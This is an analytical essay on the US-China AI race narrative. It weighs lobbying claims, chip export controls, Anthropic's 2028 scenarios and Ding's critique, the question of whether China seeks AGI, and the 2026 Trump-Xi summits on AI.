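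The argument reached ordinary voters in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website against it, with a form letter to send to legislators. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the firm warned on the site that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Other objections were that the bill was vague, that it could make developers liable for what customers did with their models, and that it would hurt start-ups. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told Fortune (2024) that it was "a light touch, basic safety bill". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

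The claim about China was true only if the bill would have slowed American companies by more than their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, whose author favours safety rules, puts American computing power at about ten times China's. A rule that raised American costs by a tenth would still leave a ninefold advantage. Liability was a better objection, because fear of lawsuits can stop a company from releasing a model at all. But that would have been a problem for start-ups whether or not China existed. It would have affected the race only if Chinese companies had supplied the missing models, which was possible, but the slogan included no argument for this.

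OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, but its argument about China was much milder. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once, saying that federal rules would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China". It mostly argued that Washington should handle national security risks and that companies might leave California. OpenAI said it supported federal regulation, and it had endorsed a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress.

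Seven months later OpenAI sent proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, referred to China or its Communist Party more than 30 times and connected China with every proposal, from building power lines to buying AI for government offices. In 2024 OpenAI had wanted the states to leave regulation to Washington. Lehane now asked Washington to override state laws like SB 1047 and to offer AI companies a "purely voluntary" partnership.

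DeepSeek's R1 had come out in between, which could justify more attention to China and perhaps lighter rules. But Trump had also taken office and revoked Biden's order, and OpenAI's tone changed to match. The simplest explanation is the discourse mirroring that China specialists described to Cerny and Truex. If that is right, the submission is poor evidence either way of what OpenAI's leaders thought about China.

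Lehane's boldest claim concerned copyright. Authors and newspapers were suing OpenAI for training its models on their work. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones lost the protection of fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He was probably right that Chinese developers would not respect American copyright, but his conclusion was an exaggeration, because American companies could pay. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books. That is about a quarter of one percent of what the four big companies planned to spend in 2026. The settlement covers past copying and does not license future use, but it gives a rough idea of how much paying might cost.

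All of this is evidence of lobbying, but the best evidence of sincere belief comes from government. Amadori and colleagues quote two Axios reporters who spoke to President Biden's senior officials. In public, the officials also talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs. In background conversations, they said that every move was meant to keep China from beating the United States in AI. Lobbyists usually sound more alarmed in public than in private, whereas these officials sounded more alarmed in private. The conversations were not quite private, since they were with journalists, but it is hard to see what the officials would have gained by exaggerating their concern about China.

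### Selling chips or withholding them

Anthropic, Nvidia and David Sacks all say that the United States must stay ahead of China. Anthropic concludes that America should keep its best chips away from Chinese companies, while Nvidia and Sacks conclude that it should sell them chips. Each company's conclusion suits its finances. A ban would handicap Anthropic's Chinese rivals and might make chips easier to get for Anthropic, which buys a lot of computing power.

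Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the fullest case for controls. It argues that Chinese labs have talent, energy and data but lack computing power. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as AI does more of the research. China was subsidising its chip industry heavily before the controls, which counts against the theory that the controls provoked the subsidies. Chinese executives also complain of the shortage, and one said that the effect of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge".

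Anthropic says China has stayed close to the United States in AI by smuggling chips, renting chips in foreign data centres, and distillation, which here means collecting an American model's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts and training a Chinese model on those answers. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington stopped all three.

Jensen Huang argues that licensed sales preserve American influence, while a ban would help Huawei build a protected market at home, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported on 2 December. A year earlier, he said that anyone who thinks China can't manufacture "is missing a big idea", and that China has twice as much energy as America (quoted in Tran, 2025). Sacks, who wants the world to run on American technology, agrees with Huang.

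Others who doubt the controls don't sell chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with earlier rules, and compensated for the weaker hardware with efficient software. R Street's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly explained controls have led other countries to push out American suppliers, even where the local alternative isn't ready.

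The disagreement is largely about how soon AI will transform economies and armies. If it happens within two or three years, Huawei can't catch up soon enough to matter, and every advanced chip that reaches China now helps a rival at the decisive moment. If it takes fifteen years, China will have its own chips long before then, and America will have given up the market for a temporary advantage. So people who work on this question tend to hold the forecast that fits their policy. Sriram Krishnan, who doubts that AGI is near, serves an administration that made exporting American technology a priority, while Anthropic, which expects transformative AI by 2028, is in the business of building it.

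Huang's argument also works only if Chinese chips are poor enough that Chinese companies want to buy Nvidia's, but good enough that a ban would soon create a serious competitor. He has said that America is "generations ahead" in chips and, on another occasion, that China is "nanoseconds behind". He could coherently mean that Chinese chips are bad now and will improve quickly if Huawei has the market to itself, but he would then have to show that they will improve that quickly. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire says the comparison depends on how many chips each country's industry can make and how good they are, and that TSMC no longer makes China's AI chips. On both measures, the figures favour Anthropic for the next few years.

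Supporters and opponents of chip export controls can both explain whatever progress China makes in AI. When Chinese models lag, Anthropic can say that the controls work, and Nvidia's supporters can say that chip sales would do no harm. When the models catch up, Anthropic can blame loopholes, and Nvidia's supporters can say that the controls have failed. Telling who is right requires knowing how much of China's progress depended on American chips.

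*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China, more than enough to fill one of the new gigawatt-scale data centres in America. So the fact that Chinese models are close to American ones does not show that withholding chips is useless, because the United States had not managed to withhold them. It doesn't show that strict enforcement would produce a two-year lead either. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from over a year to two or three months while the controls grew tighter. Smuggling and more efficient training each explain some of that, but nobody has measured how much.

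The smuggling has divided the administration. PBS News' *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in November of failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China. On 3 December Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee for more than three hours, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, told him he did not believe a word of it.

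A Chinese commentator who writes as Sleepy (2026) argues that Anthropic was behind the hearing. *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* describes a five-year hunt of Nvidia by an "Anthropic faction" of donors and former officials. According to Sleepy, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, urged a Senate panel chaired by Ricketts in December 2025 to keep chips like the H200 out of China. Two days later, Ricketts and a Democrat introduced a bill to freeze the controls for 30 months. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of a political group called Public First, whose Republican branch spent over $260,000 on Ricketts's re-election.

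That is organised lobbying, but the dates don't support the claim that Anthropic's money created the policy. The bill came before the donations. A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had recommended controls on chip-making equipment in 2020, and in March 2021 a national commission recommended keeping China two generations behind in chips. Anthropic announced its first large funding round that May. Chhabra had worked at the Georgetown centre and then in Biden's White House before he joined the company. He and others like him seem to have supported controls before joining Anthropic, which is a selection effect. Their agreement with Anthropic therefore adds little support to its case, and their salaries probably don't explain their views.

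### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's May paper centers on two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, Washington has not acted. Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Communist Party has deployed them faster at home, and cheap Chinese systems are spreading abroad along with Beijing's surveillance methods.

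The paper says that the Party is "highly motivated" to lead in AI and already uses it for censorship, repression in Xinjiang, hacking and military purposes. It never says that the Party is trying to build AGI, and it warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, although it later calls the contest for leadership "in large part a race for compute".

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied within weeks in his newsletter. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company to a church and charges it with seven unfounded assumptions:

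1. Transformative AI is about two years away, so only the next few years count.
2. New AI capabilities come into use almost immediately.
3. If Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, China will make better use of them.
4. Only two futures are possible.
5. If a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which finds and exploits software flaws, the Party would have had first access to it.
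6. Chinese labs depend on large-scale distillation.
7. A close race makes developers less careful.

On the first point, Ding notes that Amodei predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 and that Anthropic now talks about 2028. He jokes that AGI is always two years away from being two years away. But Anthropic wrote that it expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with 2027, so the forecast slipped by a year at most. Ding has a stronger argument when he says that people around him have been predicting since 2017 that AGI would arrive within two years. Repeated failed forecasts are a good reason to doubt the next one, but less so when the technology is visibly speeding up, and AI's progress during 2026 has made Ding's joke more likely to prove wrong than it was in May.

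The second and more important assumption is that a government can field a new military capability "in weeks, not years", as Anthropic claims. According to ChinAI, Anthropic's source is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies have cut the cycle of developing and testing weapons to weeks. Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, which change many industries as electricity did, and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies slowly, mostly through communications, transport and supply.

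Both could be right, because they describe different things. A program that finds software flaws needs no factory and no retrained army. With access to Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Weeks is therefore believable for hacking, but Ding's decades are the better starting point for an army's overall strength. Anthropic moves from hacking to overall military strength without saying so.

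One reader commented under the article that Ding does not take the prospect of very fast AI progress seriously and hardly discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Ding had given the subject one paragraph, about a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad code, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. Ding asks readers to imagine an entire economy or army making that adjustment.

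The reader has found a gap. For AI to accelerate AI research, only a handful of labs have to reorganise, and they are the organisations most eager to do it. The history of electricity is little guide to this step, because dynamos were not used to design better dynamos. Ding's history is relevant to the adoption step that follows, when a country with brilliant AI still has to build things and train people to use them. If the research step is fast and the adoption step is slow, a lead in models might be large and still take years to matter. Neither Ding nor Anthropic works through that case.

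He counters the third assumption by pointing out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong suppliers such as Alibaba. This is decent evidence that Chinese firms are slow to adopt new software. In Anthropic's scenario, China's adoption drive succeeds, but Anthropic offers no comparable evidence that it would.

On the fourth, Ding objects that American and Chinese AI are already mixed together. The American start-up Perplexity, for instance, lets subscribers use a Chinese model. A more damaging objection is that Anthropic describes only two of the four combinations of tight or loose controls with China falling behind or keeping up. In one, tight controls work, and in the other, loose controls fail. It leaves out the future in which tight controls fail because China finds another way, and the one in which America stays ahead without them. Its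 advice would be wrong in the first of these and unnecessary in the second. The paper does argue elsewhere that clever algorithms can't replace chips, so it has not ignored the problem, but readers who remember only the scenarios will come away with just the cases that favour the policy.

Ding partly concedes the fifth assumption, since a Chinese regulation on software vulnerabilities might oblige a lab to tell the government what its model had found. His reply to the sixth is weaker. He says a company that paid $1.5 billion over pirated books is not the right one to complain about copying. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it doesn't address whether Chinese labs copy American models. Anthropic supports the charge with an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the industry's "back door", and with the account of a former ByteDance researcher. It is less certain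 that the labs depend on distillation, and Anthropic loses money to the practice.

On the seventh, the evidence Ding picks goes against him. To question whether a large American lead would be safer, he quotes *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 model of competing teams. The sentence he quotes is about adding teams to a race, not about how close the teams are. When every team can see the others' skill, the leader's safety in that model equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead makes the leader more careful, as Anthropic says.

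The formula does support another of his points. He argues that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China, which in the model would mean more enmity. If controls lengthen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, safety stays at 0.4. The Internet Governance Project (2026) is harsher, calling it incoherent to want global rules for AI, which need China's cooperation, while denying China chips. Anthropic answers that America will negotiate best from a long lead. That is a coherent bargaining strategy, but it relies on China choosing to bargain when it could resist.

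### Whether China's government seeks AGI

China's published plans give little support to the strongest claims about its aims. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with a changing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little.

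Anthropic and its critics both cite China's AI+ plan. Anthropic reads it as a drive to integrate the most advanced AI into the economy and the state, while the critics read it as a sign that the government treats AI as it once treated the internet. The text fits both readings. AI+ doesn't mention AGI, but a plan for adopting AI would probably leave it out even if another part of the government were pursuing it, so the omission is only weak evidence that China isn't pursuing AGI. The Five-Year Plan, which is broader, does mention general AI.

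Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI project. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, since chips are harder to hide than intentions. But the US government hasn't centralised computing power either, and American companies are still racing. Chinese companies could also race, with state help but no central plan.

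The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they aim for AGI, but their funding is modest by American standards. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that relying entirely on computing power would make no sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. This makes low spending weaker evidence of low ambition, since a company that can't buy the chips may spend as little as one that doesn't want them. Export controls are one reason Chinese labs can't buy them.

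Critics of the race narrative also point out that leading Chinese scientists doubt the American approach. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that AGI will need a body that acts in the physical world. But this is a disagreement about how to reach AGI, and doesn't show that Chinese scientists aren't pursuing it. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and sounds more ordinary. When it appears in a Chinese plan or an executive's remarks, an English reader may infer a grander ambition than the writer or speaker had.

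Other signs suggest that Beijing regards AI as strategic. Amadori and colleagues cite the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Governments take such steps for industries they value, whether or not they are pursuing AGI. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the race for nuclear weapons.

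The newest evidence is ambiguous. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably want every H200 chip its companies could legally buy, so the low orders that Bessent reported could mean that Beijing puts self-sufficiency first. They could also mean that Chinese companies already had better chips through smuggling or rental. Beijing's agreement that autumn to talks on superintelligence shows that its leaders take the idea seriously enough to discuss it, but not that they are racing to build it.

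On this evidence, Altman's claim about a Manhattan Project was an exaggeration at best. OpenAI's 2025 claim that the Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" has a basis in the 2017 plan, but Lehane put it in a sentence about America approaching AGI, so a reader would probably think the 2030 goal was AGI too. Anthropic's narrower claims about the Party's wish to lead, its surveillance and its military plans are mostly sound. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* likewise describes a government that wants AI for national power and seeks that power by applying AI rapidly. Aschenbrenner's forecast that the Party would race once it took AGI seriously is still unresolved.

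### What the critics have at stake

Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led the work on *When the Chips are Down*, has gone further than this evidence allows. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That is probably close to the truth about who talks this way most. But he also calls the story a "dangerous fiction" that could come true by frightening China into racing, and he wants the two countries to cooperate, which gives him a reason to read Beijing's vague phrases as reassuring. In a Brookings discussion, one speaker who thought Americans made too much of the race still said that some people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race".

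Coefficient Giving, the main funder of Transformer, also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The China argument is the usual objection to regulating the catastrophic risks that worry the foundation, so an article that discredits the argument serves its aims. But the article also reports the foundation's part in Biden's chip policy and its close links with Anthropic, which a funder seeking favourable coverage would not have wanted included. Those passages deserve somewhat more trust than the ones about Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, where the article's conclusions suit the foundation's interests. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer and co-wrote the academic paper, so the two publications count as one source.

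At one point the article unfairly says that OpenAI cited China as a reason to "roll back copyright restrictions" on training data. OpenAI had argued that American law already allowed the training and had asked the government to keep it that way. The courts may disagree with that interpretation, but defending it is different from asking to loosen the law. The mistake makes OpenAI look greedier, as one would expect of a critic's mistake.

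Chinese commentators have their own stake. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), experts said that Washington was using the scandal around Huang as a pretext for controls it had wanted for years. Washington had wanted them for years, but that doesn't make the smuggling a pretext, and a state newspaper has good reason to present the enforcement of American law as hostility to China. Anthropic dismisses Chinese officials who call the controls futile as "likely angling to influence US policymakers", but it takes Chinese executives who complain of a chip shortage at their word, even though executives who want permission to buy American chips also have a reason to exaggerate.

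Ding is committed to the theory in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which tests how slowly general-purpose technologies spread and argues that this slow spread shapes which countries gain from them. If a two-year lead in AI made a country dominant, his theory would fail in its most important case. In his reply to Anthropic, he relies on the book twice, says that it and his other research "thoroughly" debunk the third assumption, and also cites a forthcoming paper of his own. He accuses others of dogma but is very confident in his own work. He also hints that few experts criticise Anthropic because many work there or would like to. That may be true, but it would not weaken Anthropic's claims about China.

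However, he did not adopt the theory to win this argument. He had made the same objection to Amodei's essay in January 2025, and he bases it on a historical record that others can check. He also concedes points on surveillance and on the Mythos example. His reasoning looks most motivated on the point his reader noticed, self-improving AI. That is the most likely way for this technology to break the historical pattern, and he answers it with an anecdote about three engineers.

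## Claims about China's progress and willingness to agree made by those who want a slowdown

The case for slowing AI development is easier to make if China is far behind, isn't racing, fears losing control of AI, and would sign an agreement and keep it. People who want a slowdown therefore have a motive to believe all four. In the worked example of an American policymaker, racing was worth 0.72 and slowing down 0.675, assuming China would press ahead while America slowed. If China slowed down too, China's chance of winning would stay at 20 percent, and slowing would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two policies are therefore equally good if the chance that China would follow is one in three. The policymaker should slow down if they put that chance at 50 percent but race if they put it at 20 percent, and neither guess is unreasonable.

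Some supporters of a slowdown rely less on these claims about China. Anyone who expects AI to kill everybody, whoever builds it, has little reason to mind losing the race, though they still need China to stop eventually. Amodei, who wants both a slowdown and an American lead, told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China kept developing AI anyway, as Qi reported.

The four beliefs are also less compatible than they seem. A country that is behind gains from a slowdown that binds the leader, so the further behind China is, the weaker its calls for restraint are as evidence of its fears. And if China isn't trying to build AGI, it would give up nothing by promising not to build it, so the promise would prove very little.

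Chris Hyams (2026) expressed most of these beliefs in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*. Hyams used to run the job site Indeed and sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a political fund that supports rules for AI. Two days before Xi's September visit to the White House, he wrote that China was "not close to catching up" and that its companies owned about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. He argued that these companies advanced largely by distilling American models and concluded, "If we slow down, they are likely to slow down."

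His best point is about distillation, since a lab can't learn from the answers of an American model that doesn't exist yet. But this is hard to reconcile with the claim that China is not close, because a company that copies well stays close. Chinese labs also do original work, such as the efficient training methods behind DeepSeek's models, so they would probably keep improving, but more slowly, if there were nothing new to copy. The 5 percent figure counts chips that Chinese companies own but not those they rent abroad.

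Hyams calls the argument about China a "self-serving con", partly because the administration that warns about China also let Nvidia sell chips there. Sacks thinks the sales keep China dependent on American technology. That view may be mistaken, but it is consistent with warning about China.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap differ widely because they measure different things. Qi cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which found that the best American models outperformed the best Chinese ones by 2.7 percent overall. Since early 2025, models from the two countries had traded places at the top of various benchmarks. Qi also quotes the bank JPMorgan, which thought that Chinese models released in the summer of 2026, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, were close to the American frontier. They were free to download and much cheaper to run, but the United States still led. Asia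 Society had put the lag at two or three months. According to AsiaOne, Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in chipmaking.

All of these could be right. A 2.7 percent difference in score may understate the difference in ability, because the tasks that separate two strong models are often the hardest ones. Public scores also leave out whatever companies have built but not released. A lag in months is easier to interpret, but three months is a bigger gap when the technology is improving quickly.

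The right measure of China's progress depends on the question. If the worry is that a Chinese lab might build a dangerous system, the lag between the best models matters most, since a lab three months behind would get there about three months later. Computing power is a better guide to who would win a long contest, because it determines how many experiments a country can run and how many copies of a model it can use. Hyams and Astral Codex Ten both favour safety rules and quote the figures on computing power, while Global Times quotes the 2.7 percent figure. All three have their facts right, but each has picked the measure that supports its own position.

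### A list of failed predictions

LessWrong is an internet forum where many people who fear an AI catastrophe discuss it. In 2025 a post there, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, accused the forum's members of confidently underestimating China and then failing to admit it. The post collects statements by well-known people, some of whom replied.

The harshest exchange was about Connor Leahy, a prominent campaigner against the race to AGI. About two years earlier, he had said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Leahy replied that only American companies had been stoking the race at the time, and that others had joined since. He compared himself to someone who says in 2006 that there is no recession and gets blamed for the one in 2008.

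That comparison fails because Leahy's claim was about risk, not about whether any Chinese lab was near the frontier. Risk concerns what might happen later, so anyone who said in 2006 that there was no appreciable risk of a recession was already wrong then. Leahy's prediction therefore failed. But it was one remark in a long conversation, and he later said he had changed his mind, which is what the post was asking for. The post's author nevertheless announced that Leahy had not done so, because Leahy stopped answering.

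A user called Eva_B wrote that China had "neither the resources nor any interest in competing" with America to develop AGI. Eva_B was wrong about resources. Chinese companies lacked chips, and still do, but the models of 2026 show that they had enough to compete. Eva_B was also wrong about the companies' interest, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want AGI, but may still be right about the government, whose published plans barely mention it.

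The list also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has warned of extinction from AI for two decades. One commenter took his point to be that the Communist Party would, for selfish reasons, prefer narrow AI that it could control to general AI. The commenter asked whether the post's author thought this was false, and got no real answer. Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the motive, since Chinese leaders talk a great deal about keeping AI under control. The prediction about behaviour has been less accurate, since Chinese companies have given away general-purpose models that anyone can download and alter, and the Party cannot recall them.

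The journalist Garrison Lovely had the best defence, because his claim was about what a document contained and nothing DeepSeek did could make it false. He had criticised a 793-page report by an American commission whose members wanted the United States to race to AGI. One commissioner had told Reuters that China was racing, and Lovely wrote that the report contained no evidence for this, adding that he was not asserting the opposite. He also conceded that part of a comment he had shared by the writer Gwern "doesn't hold up as well", and that DeepSeek had made the Chinese Communist Party more interested in AGI.

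Another commenter defended the predictions as a group, saying everybody had expected China to be a fast follower. In this view, China lacked computing power and its government valued stability, so it would not be the first to build an unsafe AGI. A country can follow without racing, and the forecast about who will be first is still unresolved. But Leahy and Eva_B had not described a country that would be a few months behind. This looks like one of the defenses Tetlock catalogued, in which a forecaster replaces the original claim with a safer one that held up.

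Many of these mistakes have an innocent explanation. A commenter pointed out that until a few years ago not much AI research came out of China, as Gwern had often noted. Expecting a country with a thin research record to stay behind is an ordinary error, like the American estimates of when the Soviets would have the bomb. Motivated reasoning may have contributed, but we can't tell from the list. The post's author was looking for mistakes, so the list reveals little about how often the forum was right. It also omits people who overestimated China, such as Altman with his claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project.

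The author also told Lovely that the Chinese had "obviously caught up" and might be winning. More than a year later, China had nearly caught up on the best public models but was still well short on chips.

### Whether catching up makes a slowdown futile

The post's author argued that Chinese progress was a reason to give up on slowing down, because campaigners had said China would want to pause and there was now proof that it wasn't pausing. A sympathetic reader agreed that people had been wrong to think Chinese AI was too far behind to matter, but replied that "China won't follow" was still only the author's theory.

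Chinese labs pressed ahead in 2025, but the United States was not pausing either, so a China willing to match an American slowdown had nothing to match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that while America was racing, such a China would press ahead 95 percent of the time and a China determined never to slow down would press ahead 100 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95, so seeing Chinese labs press ahead should barely change anyone's estimate of whether China would agree to a joint slowdown.

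Chinese progress makes it riskier for America to slow down alone. In the worked example, suppose it raises China's chance of winning against a slower America from 50 to 60 percent. Slowing down alone is then worth 0.63, and to favor a slowdown, the policymaker must think China has a 50 percent chance of following, up from 33 percent. But a stronger China would also do better if America raced. If its chance of winning that race also rises, from 20 to 30 percent, the chance of China following needs to be only about 37 percent. In this example, the news that China has caught up hardly changes the case for a slowdown.

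### The race as a dangerous fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 "dangerous fiction" argument makes three claims, each of which could be wrong even if the others are right: that Beijing was not racing, that the story of a race is mostly American, and that telling that story could start a race.

Evidence of a large state project would refute the claim about Beijing. When pressed for a test, Lovely suggested watching for a government that gathered much of its country's computing power into projects it owned or contracted. His example came from the scenario *AI 2027*, where almost half of China's AI computing power ends up with a single group. No such project is publicly known. Lovely accepted that the United States would fail this test too, and said that some American companies were racing but the country wasn't. The post's author objected that a race doesn't need a central plan.

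Chinese state media, like some American politicians, describe AI as a contest between the two countries. Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how officials and internet users in both countries talked about DeepSeek. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead and left America following. Xinhua was talking about technological prestige, however, and the idea that superintelligence will bring lasting dominance still comes mainly from Americans.

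Liu and Widder describe how talk of a US-China AI race might help bring one about. People use the talk to justify spending and restrictions, which are then cited as proof of the race. For example, when DeepSeek succeeded with the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the export controls, people used its success to argue for more controls.

The missile gap lends this theory some support. The Soviet lead that Americans feared did not exist in 1960, but America went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and by the end of the decade the Soviets had roughly as many long-range missiles as America did. The Soviets had other reasons to build, including their humiliation over Cuba in 1962, so even in this case it is hard to say how much of their build-up was caused by American fears.

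Liu and Widder go too far in saying that the race is not a fact that the commentary describes. Even if the race began with talk, it is real once both sides are competing. American and Chinese companies would compete for customers even if no politician mentioned a race.

The claims that the race is a fiction and that it is a self-fulfilling prophecy are hard to refute when combined. If China doesn't race, the story was false, and if it does, the people who told the story provoked it. Leahy argued this way when he said that those who stoked the race "got what they asked for". Saying beforehand what would show that China was acting for its own reasons would avoid this problem. China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 dates from 2017, well before the export controls, which counts against the idea that Americans invented the whole rivalry. If Lovely is right that DeepSeek increased the Party's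 interest in AGI, then a Chinese success did more to raise that interest than American rhetoric did. Chinese documents that justified spending on AGI by pointing to American plans would be good evidence that the prophecy was self-fulfilling.

Believing the prophecy also gives people a reason to keep quiet. If talk of a race can start one, mentioning evidence of Chinese progress does harm. One LessWrong commenter guessed that opponents of the race were "a bit lazy to point out stuff that would accelerate the race". Someone who withholds such evidence may have accurate beliefs, but people who rely on them for news will underestimate China just as if they had reasoned badly themselves.

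### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The last two meetings are the best recent evidence of whether China would agree to limits on AI.

Like people who want a slowdown, Trump imagined that Beijing agreed with him. As the Washington summit began on 24 September, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "That is China's position also" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But Xi used the visit to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

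The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. The Chinese statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, says "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Despite their American name, the talks therefore don't show that China's leaders take superintelligence seriously.

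China's Commerce Ministry said China and the US had already held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each side would have to disclose. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), found no major breakthroughs. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought regular contact between officials and between the two militaries could make relations more durable.

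Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 19 November Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what these would be. The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent then announced the agreement to keep humans involved in major military actions.

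Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, does not mention guardrails or military decisions. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the only agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship. This doesn't prove Bessent wrong, because the account also leaves out the trade truce, which certainly exists, but an agreement that only the US has described is a weak basis for a stronger one.

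Supporters of a slowdown can fairly point out that Xi asked for more restraint than Trump did at both meetings, which is evidence against the claim that China would never discuss limits.

Still, Xi risked little by saying this. He would have said roughly the same thing whether he wanted a binding agreement or only wanted to look responsible while Chinese companies caught up, knowing that Trump would refuse. Neither government proposed a slowdown, so China had no chance to accept or decline one. Better evidence would be a concession China would rather not make, such as letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre or reporting an embarrassing accident through the new channel.

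### What Chinese officials fear

Hyams cites Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, who argued in September 2026 that AI threatened Party rule and called for more control over AI. Hyams also lists Chinese rules on deepfakes and child protection, and a court ruling that companies may not replace workers with AI.

This is good evidence that the Party will restrain AI companies when it sees a threat to order. It also supports the argument that the more power-hungry one thinks the Party is, the more one can trust it to stop an AI that might escape its control. But Chen's fear is about the Party's hold on China, and a government could respond to that fear by building powerful AI under close supervision, without slowing down. None of the rules on Hyams's list limits how capable a model may be. Officials might also hide an accident from their superiors, as Soviet officials did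 after Chernobyl.

### Keeping and checking an agreement

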